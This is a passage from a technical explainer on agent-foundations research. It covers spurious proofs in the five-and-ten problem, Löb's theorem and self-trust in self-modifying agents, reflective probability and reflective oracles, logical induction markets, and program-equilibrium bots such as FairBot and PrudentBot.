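universe():
    return agent()

agent():
    search for a proof that, for some x and y with x > y,
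        if agent() = 5 then universe() = x, and
        if agent() = 10 then universe() = y
    if the search finds one, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

The agent takes the $5 only if it finds a proof that this pays better than taking the $10. If it searches for long enough, it finds such a proof and takes the $5. This is surprising because the agent receives exactly the amount it takes, so we would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10.

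In formal logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. If A is false, the whole sentence is true, whatever B is. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0". Then:

1. Suppose P is provable, with a proof that the search reaches.
2. The agent finds a suitable proof and takes the $5.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
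4. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The proof system can carry out steps 1 to 4 itself, so it proves this implication.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

(Because the search has a time limit, a careful version of the argument needs the bounded form of Löb's theorem.) Everything the system proves here is true, including the sentence the agent acts on, which says what happens if it takes the $10. But that sentence is true only because the agent never takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Searching longer doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

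The example may seem rigged. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that such an agent isn't maximising anything, because its programmer has told it to look for one arbitrary statement. *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* compares the agent to a person who has decided to do something terrible if he can prove that he will do it, and to have a coffee otherwise. By Löb's theorem, he does the terrible thing. His obvious mistake is to treat a proof that he will do it as a reason to do it.

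Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making $5 the action the agent takes when it finds a proof. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what both actions pay, then take the action that pays more. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the genuine proof is very short here. But this depends on the world being simple. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Vladimir Slepnev considers a world that runs a long calculation before it pays out the larger sum. A genuine proof has to follow the calculation, while the spurious proof stays short because it can ignore it. If the calculation ended in a payment of zero, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right choice by luck.

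### Repairs and their costs

Making the agent less certain of what it will do solves only part of the problem. An agent that is sure it won't take the $10 can't calculate the expected value of taking it in the usual way, because that means dividing by a probability of zero. Allowing for a small chance of a hardware fault makes the division possible, but the result can still be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that always takes the left-hand path. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, so it expects going right to come with the other consequences of that damage. It therefore keeps going left without having learned anything about the right-hand path.

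The agent could instead occasionally try every action at random and learn from the results. This works only if it can't tell when it is about to experiment, since otherwise it might treat the experiments as a special case. Even then, it learns only what happens when it departs from its usual policy. Suppose it applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a rare random theft but would never hire an applicant that steals as a policy, so the agent's experiments would make stealing look better than it is.

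Fallenstein's note lists a repair by Slepnev called playing chicken. The agent first searches for a proof that it won't take the $10, and takes the $10 if it finds one. If there were a spurious proof that taking the $10 pays nothing, then that proof and the genuine proof that it pays $10 would together prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent would find this combined proof and take the money, making the proved statement false. So if the system proves only truths, no such spurious proof exists within the range of the search. The first search must be long enough to cover the genuine proof too, which may be very long in a complicated world. The agent also loses some self-knowledge, since it can never find a proof in advance that it will reject an option. And if its axioms contain an error, it may take a terrible action because it has proved that it won't.

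Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents avoid the problem because they never compare actions. They look for one action that provably reaches a fixed goal, such as getting at least $7, and take it. Fallenstein points out that this proof is about the action the agent actually takes, so its "if" part is true. But with a goal of at least $5, such an agent might take the $5 bill and miss the $10. Fallenstein also shows that the problem returns when the agent has a default action and looks for improvements on it. If the default is to take the $10, the agent can prove that if it takes the default, it gets 1, and so switch to the $5. The proved statement is then true because the agent doesn't take the default.

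A comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* discusses a proof search whose axioms don't include the agent's source code. The search then can't derive what the agent will do once it finds a proof, so the argument fails at step 2. The commenter observes that this restores the separation between the agent and its world. An agent separated in this way would find it hard to reason about copies of itself, or about other programs that read its code.

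Probabilities alone don't remove the difficulty either. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a version of the five-and-ten problem for agents that use logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to claims they haven't yet proved. These agents learn from what they observe, but never observe the results of actions they don't take.

People choose between the bills easily, even when they already know which one they will take. The puzzle for Demski and Garrabrant is that nobody can yet write down what people are doing when they weigh an option they are certain to reject. The two researchers don't expect future machines to pass up $10 bills.

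### Trusting on evidence

One view is that the Löbian obstacle matters only for agents that need a proof to trust themselves, and that nobody is building such agents. Most agents don't need one. Someone who has kept accurate accounts for ten years expects to add up correctly tomorrow because of that record. AI systems that modify themselves also rely on evidence. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes coding agents that edit their own code, with a search that favours the versions that score best on programming benchmarks.

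This is a fair point about practice, and the theorems don't contradict it. They rule out only a guarantee that a system gives itself. The old trader can prove that its successor will buy only what the successor has proved safe, but it can't prove that those proofs are right, so whoever approves the handover needs other evidence that they are. That evidence is excellent for Peano Arithmetic, which mathematicians have used for more than a century without finding a contradiction. The gap between "the successor judges this safe" and "this is safe" is much larger when the successor relies on the judgment of a neural network.

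People are in the same position. The physicist Roger Penrose argued in books from 1989 and 1994 that humans can see the truth of statements that a formal system can't prove, and so can't be machines. Grigoryan replies that a machine with a stronger system can do this too, and that people can do it only for systems they can examine from the outside. Nobody has done it for the whole of their own reasoning.

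Evidence about agents has weaknesses of its own. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's benchmark score does not reliably predict how well it will later improve itself, although other researchers had selected agents on the assumption that it does. In a description of his research for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Demski accepts that nobody can prove absolute safety without making assumptions. But he notes that observations of intelligent agents are harder to generalise, because such agents can break patterns that would otherwise hold.

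Small risks also add up over many handovers. If each handover has a 99.9 per cent chance of going well, independently of the others, the chance that a thousand in a row go well is about 37 per cent. Later versions might catch earlier mistakes, which would improve the odds, but a version with a damaged goal may not try to repair it. This accumulated risk is the best argument for seeking proofs where they are available, even if the first handover would be safe enough without one.

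### Agents that don't want to change themselves

Recent work on tiling mostly drops the requirement of proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A property tiles if an agent that has it trusts its later selves in this sense. The agents in the paper choose whatever has the highest expected value, and Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to reasoning with probabilities.

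The agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the response that an agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. In one version, the agent plans for every situation at once. For any plan in which the agent rewrites itself, there is another that produces the same behaviour without the rewriting. If rewards depend only on behaviour, the two plans do equally well, so the agent never has a positive reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has planned everything in advance doesn't have to trust anyone.

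In the other version, the agent chooses one response at a time without knowing what it will choose elsewhere, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a button twice, choosing red or green each time, and forgets the first press before the second. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent assigns probability q to having pressed red the first time, pressing red is worth 5q dollars on average and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q). It therefore presses red whenever q is above two thirds, though it would have done better to program itself to press green both times.

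Demski and colleagues therefore assume that such failures don't arise, and that each self-modification changes only one response and can't set off further modifications. Under these and a few other conditions, they prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it knows only the rule it will follow later, not the actions it will take. They concede that one of the conditions is very strong. The agent must estimate the value of its later choice as well as if it already knew the choice, which is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

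This definition of trust is also weaker than the everyday one, because an agent with a harmful goal, or with mistaken beliefs about its own abilities, may be content to stay as it is. For humans to trust an AI in this sense, they would have to look at how it makes decisions and find nothing they wanted to change, which is a separate question from whether the AI trusts itself.

Demski has since tried to improve the result by letting different instances of an agent communicate, but he reports in notes from October 2025 that the proof sketch he started from was wrong. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to the 2025 paper, lets the agent misjudge the value of its later choices. An error of a given size can make a self-modification look better than it is by at most that amount, and under further conditions the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns.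 Large errors can still happen if they become rarer over time, and in a real system one bad self-modification could remove the property the theorem was meant to preserve.

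## Can probabilities replace proof when a system reasons about itself?

The Löbian obstacle concerns proof, which doesn't allow for degrees of confidence. An agent that can't prove its successor's judgments correct might still give them a 99 per cent chance of being correct, which would be enough for many purposes. But a system that assigns probabilities to sentences must also deal with sentences about those probabilities, such as "the system gives this sentence a probability below one half". Researchers have found several ways to do this without contradiction. They differ mainly in how much computation they need, and some need more than any computer could provide.

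### Tarski's theorem and a loophole

In 1933 the logician Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent language that can express basic arithmetic can't define its own truth. Suppose it could define a predicate True that applies to all of its true sentences and no others. Then for every sentence A, "True(A)" would be equivalent to A. The method behind Gödel's theorem lets us write a sentence G that is equivalent to "not True(G)". But "True(G)" is also equivalent to G, so "True(G)" is equivalent to its own negation, which is a contradiction.

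A richer language can define truth for the original language, but not for itself. Logicians who want to use a single language have to weaken the rules for "true". *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) names two rules that lead to a contradiction when combined, factivity and necessitation. Under factivity, if a sentence is true, then what it states holds. Under necessitation, anyone who has proved a sentence may add that it is true. Some theories of truth give up factivity, and others give up necessitation.

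In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with probability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that hosted the work, announced the result in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) and called it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

Let P(A) be the probability that the system assigns to sentence A. These probabilities must be coherent, which means that they obey the usual laws of probability and that every provable sentence gets probability 1. The language also has a symbol for P, so it can express claims about the system's own probabilities. The reflection principle says that for any fractions a and b:

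if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1

So if P(A) is 0.7, the system is certain that P(A) lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and also between 0.699 and 0.701. It doesn't have to be certain that P(A) is exactly 0.7.

This small gap prevents the contradiction. Take a sentence H that is equivalent to "P(H) < 1". If P(H) were below 1, the system would be certain that it was, and so certain of H, which would make P(H) equal to 1. So P(H) must be 1, which makes H false even though the system is certain of it. Because it is certain of H, the system is certain that P(H) is below 1, but it is also certain that P(H) is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on. It therefore believes that P(H) falls short of 1 by an infinitesimal, a positive amount smaller than every fraction 1/n.

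Ordinary arithmetic has no infinitesimals. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent system that obeys the principle gives all its probability to "non-standard" versions of arithmetic, which contain extra, infinitely large numbers. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves a limit much like Gödel's second theorem. The system can be certain that it is coherent, but it must give probability zero to the claim that it is coherent and also obeys a version of the principle stated in its own language.

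The 2013 proof shows that suitable probabilities exist, but not how to calculate them. No program can calculate a coherent set of probabilities for all of arithmetic. If a program could, it could also go through the sentences of arithmetic in order, each time adding either the sentence or its negation, whichever was more likely given those already chosen. This would produce a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic, which Gödel's work implies no program can do.

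### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers some class of questions for programs that consult it. An oracle could determine whether any ordinary program halts, but it couldn't do this for every program that consults it, because such a program could ask whether it will halt and then do the opposite. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that can handle such programs because it sometimes answers at random.

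Each question to the oracle is whether a program M returns 1 with probability greater than a given number p. M may toss coins and consult the same oracle, but it must be practically certain to halt, and it must return 0 or 1. The oracle always answers yes if the probability is greater than p and always answers no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

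Let M be a program that queries the oracle about whether M will return 1 with probability greater than 0.5. M returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, then M returns 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If q is below 0.5, M returns 1 more than half the time. The oracle should then always answer yes, which would make q equal to 1.
- If q is above 0.5, M returns 1 less than half the time. The oracle should then always answer no, which would make q equal to 0.
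- If q is 0.5, M returns 1 exactly half the time, and the rules allow a random answer.

Only the last case is consistent. As with the self-consistent forecasts discussed earlier, the oracle gets M's odds right, but its answer doesn't reveal what M will return on a particular run.

Any other program can find M's odds by asking the oracle about different values of p. The oracle always answers yes for 0.4 and no for 0.6. The program can halve the range with each question, which gives the odds to within a thousandth after ten questions. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that this search uses only M's description and never runs M.

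Wyeth and colleagues also allow programs that may run forever. Suppose a program returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never halts. The oracle answers as if the program returned 1 with some probability between 0.3 and 0.5, and 0 the rest of the time. The oracle's answers therefore don't reveal whether the program halts.

No ordinary program can do what a reflective oracle does, even if it can toss coins, because the diagonal argument still applies. A second program could go through the first program's possible coin tosses, estimate its usual answer to a question about the second program, and do the opposite without tossing any coins. The question would then have a definite correct answer, and the first program would sometimes get it wrong.

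Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, however. A program can produce estimates that converge on the oracle's probabilities, but nobody can tell how close the latest estimate is. Halting is also limit-computable. A program can start with the answer that another program runs forever, and change the answer if that program stops. The answer is eventually right in every case, but while it is still "runs forever", nobody can be sure that it is final.

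### Agents that predict each other

In the game Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players were deterministic programs that could predict each other perfectly, whichever was about to lose would switch, so no pair of choices would be stable.

Fallenstein and colleagues give each player access to the same reflective oracle. Each player asks the oracle whether a small program returns 1 with probability above one half, and plays heads if the answer is yes. The program returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2, where u₁ and u₀ are the player's expected winnings from heads and tails. This probability is above one half exactly when the expected winnings from heads are higher.

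Suppose the second player chooses heads with probability h. The first player then expects to win h dollars from heads and 1 − h from tails, so its small program returns 1 with probability h. If h is above one half, the first player will always play heads. But then the second player would always play tails, and h would be zero. The only consistent result is that both players choose heads half the time.

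This is the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players of this kind always reach a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. A game with several equilibria therefore has several possible oracles, and the players coordinate only because they use the same one.

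Agents that learn about each other from experience face what game theorists call the grain of truth problem. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that a player who updates its beliefs by the rules of probability will learn to predict its opponents if it gave their actual strategies some probability at the start. But the opponents also choose the best responses to their own beliefs, so the set of strategies that the players consider possible must include the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

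A small set of strategies can contain the best responses to beliefs about which of its strategies the other player is using. Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each strategy in the set cooperates until a chosen round or until the other player defects, then defects forever. A player who expects the other to defect first in round 10 does best to start defecting in round 9, and that strategy is also in the set. The set of all computable strategies is more interesting, but it lacks this property because the best response to beliefs about all of them is generally not computable.

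In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used the set of all strategies that a program can carry out with the help of a reflective oracle. This set includes every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the set. In a 2025 paper, Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper didn't fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The players in the 2016 paper used Thompson sampling, picking one hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true. The 2025 paper instead gives a proof for players who maximise their expected winnings in a known, repeated game.

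Wyeth and colleagues still use Thompson sampling for games that the players don't know in advance. They prove that some limit-computable strategies work in any computable game. As play continues, the probability that each player's strategy is within any chosen margin of the best response approaches 1. The theorem shows that this is possible in principle, but it doesn't bound how long it takes.

### Agents that predict themselves

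*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to design agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. The design starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI treats its own decisions as separate from the world it predicts, whereas the new agents assign probabilities to whole universes that include the agent.

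Giving universes with shorter descriptions a higher starting probability makes an agent's own behaviour evidence about similar agents. Suppose one agent takes 1,000 bits to describe. Two unrelated agents then take about 2,000 bits, but two copies take only slightly more than 1,000, because the description can specify the agent once and add that there are two. Each extra bit halves a universe's starting probability, so the agent starts out strongly expecting others to resemble it.

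In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. An agent that gives probability m to the other player making the same choice expects 3m from cooperating and m + 4(1 − m) from defecting. Cooperating is better if m is above two thirds, and m is 1 if the other player is an exact copy of the agent in the same situation.

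Fallenstein and colleagues' agents would defect here, even against a copy. They use causal decision theory, so they hold the other player's choice fixed when comparing actions, and defecting then always yields 1 more. Meulemans and colleagues favour evidential decision theory, in which an agent considers what each action would indicate about the other player. Both kinds of agent can use a reflective oracle, so the oracle doesn't settle which theory is better.

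Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents act almost optimally according to their own beliefs. This guarantee is limited because an agent gets no direct evidence about actions it never takes, as in the five-and-ten problem. No computer could run the full design, which considers every computable universe. The paper presents it as an ideal to compare with current AI agents built on language models, which also use a single model to predict both their own actions and their observations.

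### A market in sentences

An ordinary program can carry out logical induction because the method does not require its probabilities to be right from the start. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 0.7. The program publishes new prices every day while a separate process proves theorems, for example by listing on day n everything that Peano Arithmetic can prove in at most n characters.

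Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n grows only polynomially with n. It exploits the market if, given what the process has proved so far, its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader has risked only $10 and makes 50 cents on every share it buys from then on.

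A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. Traders don't need to understand a sentence to correct its price. If a share in A and a share in "not A" cost 80 cents together, buying both makes a 20-cent profit whichever is true.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can calculate such prices. On day n, it does the following:

1. Take the first n traders from a list that includes every efficient trader.
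2. Scale down their orders so that none can lose more than a fixed budget, and combine them into one large trader that gives less weight to traders further down the list.
3. Search for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The large trader's gains over all days add up to less than $1, so it can't exploit the market. If any trader on the list could exploit it, the large trader could too, so none of them can.

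In step 3, the orders depend on the prices and the prices depend on the orders. Garrabrant and colleagues resolve this apparent circularity by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that suitable prices always exist.

### "My price for this sentence today is below one half"

Pₙ(A) is the price of sentence A on day n, and Cₙ is a sentence equivalent to "Pₙ(Cₙ) < 1/2". If the price of Cₙ is 40 cents, Cₙ is true and anyone who buys a share gains 60 cents. If the price is 60 cents, Cₙ is false and anyone who sells a share gains 60 cents. A trader that bought whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold otherwise would make money at any price, but the continuity rule doesn't allow a sudden switch from buying to selling.

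A permitted trader might buy 100 × (0.5 − price) shares, where a negative number means selling:

| Price | Shares bought | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 cents | 10 | $6.00 |
| 49 cents | 1 | 51 cents |
| 49.99 cents | 0.01 | about half a cent |
| 50 cents | 0 | 0 |

The market can make this trader's gain as small as necessary by setting the price close enough to 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Pₙ(Cₙ) approaches 1/2 as n grows. Each Cₙ is still true or false, and anyone with enough time can find out which by calculating that day's exact price. But the price ends up so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side it is on.

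The same approach gives a general result about self-knowledge. Take any sequence of sentences A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on that a program can write out efficiently, and any probabilities a and b. Then:

if a + δₙ < Pₙ(Aₙ) < b − δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(Aₙ) < b") > 1 − εₙ

Here δₙ and εₙ are small margins that shrink to zero over time. If today's price is clearly between a and b, or clearly outside that range, the market assigns a probability close to 1 to that fact. This resembles the 2013 reflection principle, but with small ordinary margins instead of infinitesimal ones.

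### Trusting later prices

Two further results concern the market's trust in its own future prices. Let f(n) be some day after day n, and let Eₙ be the expected value according to the prices on day n. The first result is:

Pₙ(Aₙ) ≈ Eₙ(P_f(n)(Aₙ))

The difference between the two sides shrinks to zero. The market therefore learns not to price a sentence at 30 cents today while expecting to price it at 60 cents later. The second result is, roughly:

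Pₙ(Aₙ, given that P_f(n)(Aₙ) > p) ≥ p

If a logical inductor received the information that it would later assign a sentence a probability above 95%, it would assign that sentence a probability of about 95% or more today, even if it had previously assigned a low one. A logical inductor can still use its later confidence as good evidence where the Löbian obstacle rules out a proof.

This trust has a sensible exception. Let Dₙ be equivalent to "P_f(n)(Dₙ) < 1/2". If the later price is at least 50 cents, Dₙ is false, so today's price for Dₙ conditional on that later price should be close to zero. The exact theorem allows for such cases with a condition that takes effect gradually around p instead of at a sharp cut-off.

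A logical inductor also gains limited confidence in the consistency of Peano Arithmetic. For any computable function g, even one that grows extremely fast, the probability it assigns to "Peano Arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with g(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. But the probability it assigns to "Peano Arithmetic is consistent", which has no limit on proof length, never approaches 1.

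These guarantees hold only in the long run. An agent deciding today whether to hand over to a successor couldn't tell whether its prices were reliable yet. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate how long every provable sentence will take to get within a given distance of $1. If one could, it could be used to determine whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do.

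The calculations are also far too slow to use. Step 3 tries one list of prices after another and checks each against every combination of true and false sentences. With 100 unrelated sentences, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the running time as "abysmal" and don't intend the algorithm for practical use. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that the polynomial time limit on traders isn't crucial. A stricter limit would make the market faster but cause it to miss more patterns.

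A logical inductor is also not an agent. It has no goals and makes no decisions, so its trust in its later prices is no evidence of whether a successor would act well. It also can't be directed at one question, so a user who wanted to know whether a particular successor was safe would have to wait while the market priced sentences about everything else.

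## Can two programs cooperate by reading each other's code?

Fallenstein and colleagues gave players a shared reflective oracle, which lets them work out the probabilities of each other's choices. These players would still defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each one treats the other's choice as fixed. Programs that read each other's code can do better, because a programmer can make one program's choice depend on what the other is going to do.

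### A game between programmers

In the podcast interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld describes the dilemma as a choice between taking $1 for yourself (defecting) and giving the other player $3 (cooperating). As in the earlier example, each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $4 and the other player gets nothing.

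In another version of the game, each player submits a program instead of choosing directly. Each program receives the other's source code and returns "cooperate" or "defect". The programs play only once, so reputation plays no role. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player would gain by switching to a different program while the other player's stayed the same. Two programs that always defect form a program equilibrium, just as mutual defection is an equilibrium of the ordinary game. But there are also program equilibria in which both programs cooperate.

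### Comparing texts

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Economists described it in the 1980s, and Tennenholtz rediscovered it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. If both players submit it, each gets $3. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most $1, so neither has a reason to switch.

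Text comparison can also support much less equal outcomes. In Oesterheld's example, one program always cooperates and the other cooperates 60 per cent of the time, and each defects if the other departs from this arrangement. With the payoffs above, the first player gets $1.80 on average and the second gets $3.40. The first player still has no reason to submit a different program, since that would earn only $1. In general, an outcome can be a program equilibrium if it gives each player at least what that player could get while being punished.

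CliqueBot's weakness is that it ignores what the opponent does. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* points out that adding a comment to one of two copies makes them defect against each other. An extra space has the same effect. Two programs would also defect against each other if their programmers had the same idea but wrote it differently, one as "if the texts match, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other as "if the texts differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". A programmer can add a list of other acceptable texts, but this helps only with programs the programmer has already seen.

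Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winner included those words in its code but defected.

### Searching for a proof

Barasz and colleagues' FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano Arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If Peano Arithmetic proves only truths, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. Barasz and colleagues call such a program unexploitable.

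The outcome is much less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only after proving that the other will, which looks like a stand-off. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty a version of this question, giving them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95 per cent guessed that the search for a proof would fail and the programs would defect.

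In fact they cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. Barasz and colleagues give a proof that also covers two FairBots with different code. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the sentence "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". As before, □ means "it is provable that". Peano Arithmetic can prove each of these lines:

| Line | Formula | In words | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
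| 1 | (□A → B) and (□B → A) | If A is provable, FairBot 2 cooperates. If B is provable, FairBot 1 cooperates. | The two programs' code |
| 2 | (□A and □B) → (A and B) | If A and B are both provable, both programs cooperate. | Line 1 |
| 3 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | If "both cooperate" is provable, so is each half of it. | A proof of both halves gives a proof of each |
| 4 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | If it is provable that both cooperate, they do. | Lines 2 and 3 |
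| 5 | A and B | Both cooperate. | Line 4 and Löb's theorem |

Line 4 has the form Löb's theorem requires, "if P is provable, then P is true", with "both cooperate" as P. Since line 5 has a proof, each FairBot eventually finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and so cooperates.

The only fact about the programs that the proof above uses is that finding the right proof makes them cooperate. It never retraces a FairBot's search, which would involve retracing the other's search, and so on. The argument for a stand-off depends on the assumption that a proof about a FairBot has to do this. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the same point about a FairBot facing its own copy: if a proof of cooperation exists, the program's condition is satisfied.

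FairBots can therefore cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They can also use different proof systems, provided that each system can prove everything provable in some shared system where Löb's theorem holds and which is strong enough for the argument.

The proof doesn't depend on cooperation being good for the players, so it also works with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. Critch and colleagues also consider CupodBot, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection". By the swapped argument, two CupodBots prove that they will both defect, and then do. Like two FairBots, they end up doing the opposite of their default, which is to defect for FairBot and to cooperate for CupodBot.

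When FairBot plays a program that always cooperates, it cooperates and gets $3, although it could safely have defected and got $4. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it can prove two things: that the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot, and that the opponent will defect against DefectBot, the program that always defects. A program that cooperates with everyone fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

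The second proof needs a slightly stronger system than Peano Arithmetic. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano Arithmetic doesn't prove falsehoods of this kind, and by Gödel's second theorem, Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. For this proof, PrudentBot therefore uses Peano Arithmetic with an added axiom stating that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. It can then cooperate with FairBot and with other PrudentBots.

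### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described can't be used in practice, because its search never ends when there is no proof to find. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, by Andrew Critch, limits the search. FairBotₖ looks only at proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none.

Critch needed a version of Löb's theorem for such searches. Let p(k) be a claim about the number k, and let □ₙ mean "it is provable in at most n characters that". Roughly, the theorem states:

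if the system proves "for every k, □f(k) p(k) → p(k)", then for some number K it proves "for every k above K, p(k)"

Here f(k) limits proof length and must grow faster than the logarithm of k, assuming the system can verify its own proofs efficiently. For FairBot, p(k) is "two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate" and f(k) is k. The condition holds because FairBotₖ cooperates if a proof of at most k characters exists.

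A single proof establishes the conclusion for every k above K, so the proof's length doesn't depend on k. Applying it to a particular k takes little more than writing out that number, and a billion has only ten digits. If the general proof took a million characters, a FairBot with a limit of a billion would have ample room for the proof it needs. The two programs don't need the same limit, as long as both limits are high enough.

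No one yet knows how high that is. Levine suggests starting by finding the lowest limit at which two specific programs cooperate in a weak proof system.

The search can also take too long, because going through all texts in alphabetical order takes exponentially longer as the proof gets longer. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If the programmers put the proof of mutual cooperation first on the list, both programs can finish in a fraction of a second. This works for opponents the programmers expected, but other opponents would require a search that is good at finding proofs. If a program's code is too tangled for the search to find a proof in time, a FairBot defects against it, even if it would have cooperated.

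### Simulating the other program

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider running the opponent's program more practical than proving things about it. They note that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. Simulation also treats programs that behave identically the same way, even if their code differs.

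Two programs that each run the other to the end never finish. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld avoids this by having the program occasionally cooperate without looking:

```
def grounded_fairbot(opponent):
    if random() < e:
        return "cooperate"
    else:
        return opponent(grounded_fairbot)
```

The last line runs the opponent against this same program and copies the result. Suppose e is 0.05 and the program faces a copy of itself. It has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it runs the copy, which has the same chance, and so on. The chain averages 1/e, or 20, runs and exceeds 100 runs about 0.6 per cent of the time. The last run returns "cooperate", and each earlier run copies that answer, so the two programs always cooperate.

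The drawback is a small risk of exploitation. Against DefectBot, the program cooperates 5 per cent of the time, so DefectBot gets $1.15 on average instead of $1, still far less than the $3 its owner could have had by cooperating. In general, an opponent that cooperates with probability q gets 1 + 3e + q(2 − 3e) dollars on average. As long as e is below two thirds, this average is highest when q is 1, so two copies of the program are a program equilibrium.

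An opponent can't cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, because both runs use the same code and input. It could do so if something else, such as a clock, let it tell the two runs apart.

Oesterheld compares the design to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The deeper simulations stand in for earlier rounds, though the real game is played only once. He uses the same approach to turn other strategies for repeated games into programs, although Cooper and colleagues note that it doesn't apply to all games. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* criticizes these programs because they can take a long time to run. Raising e shortens the chain of simulations but makes the program easier to exploit.

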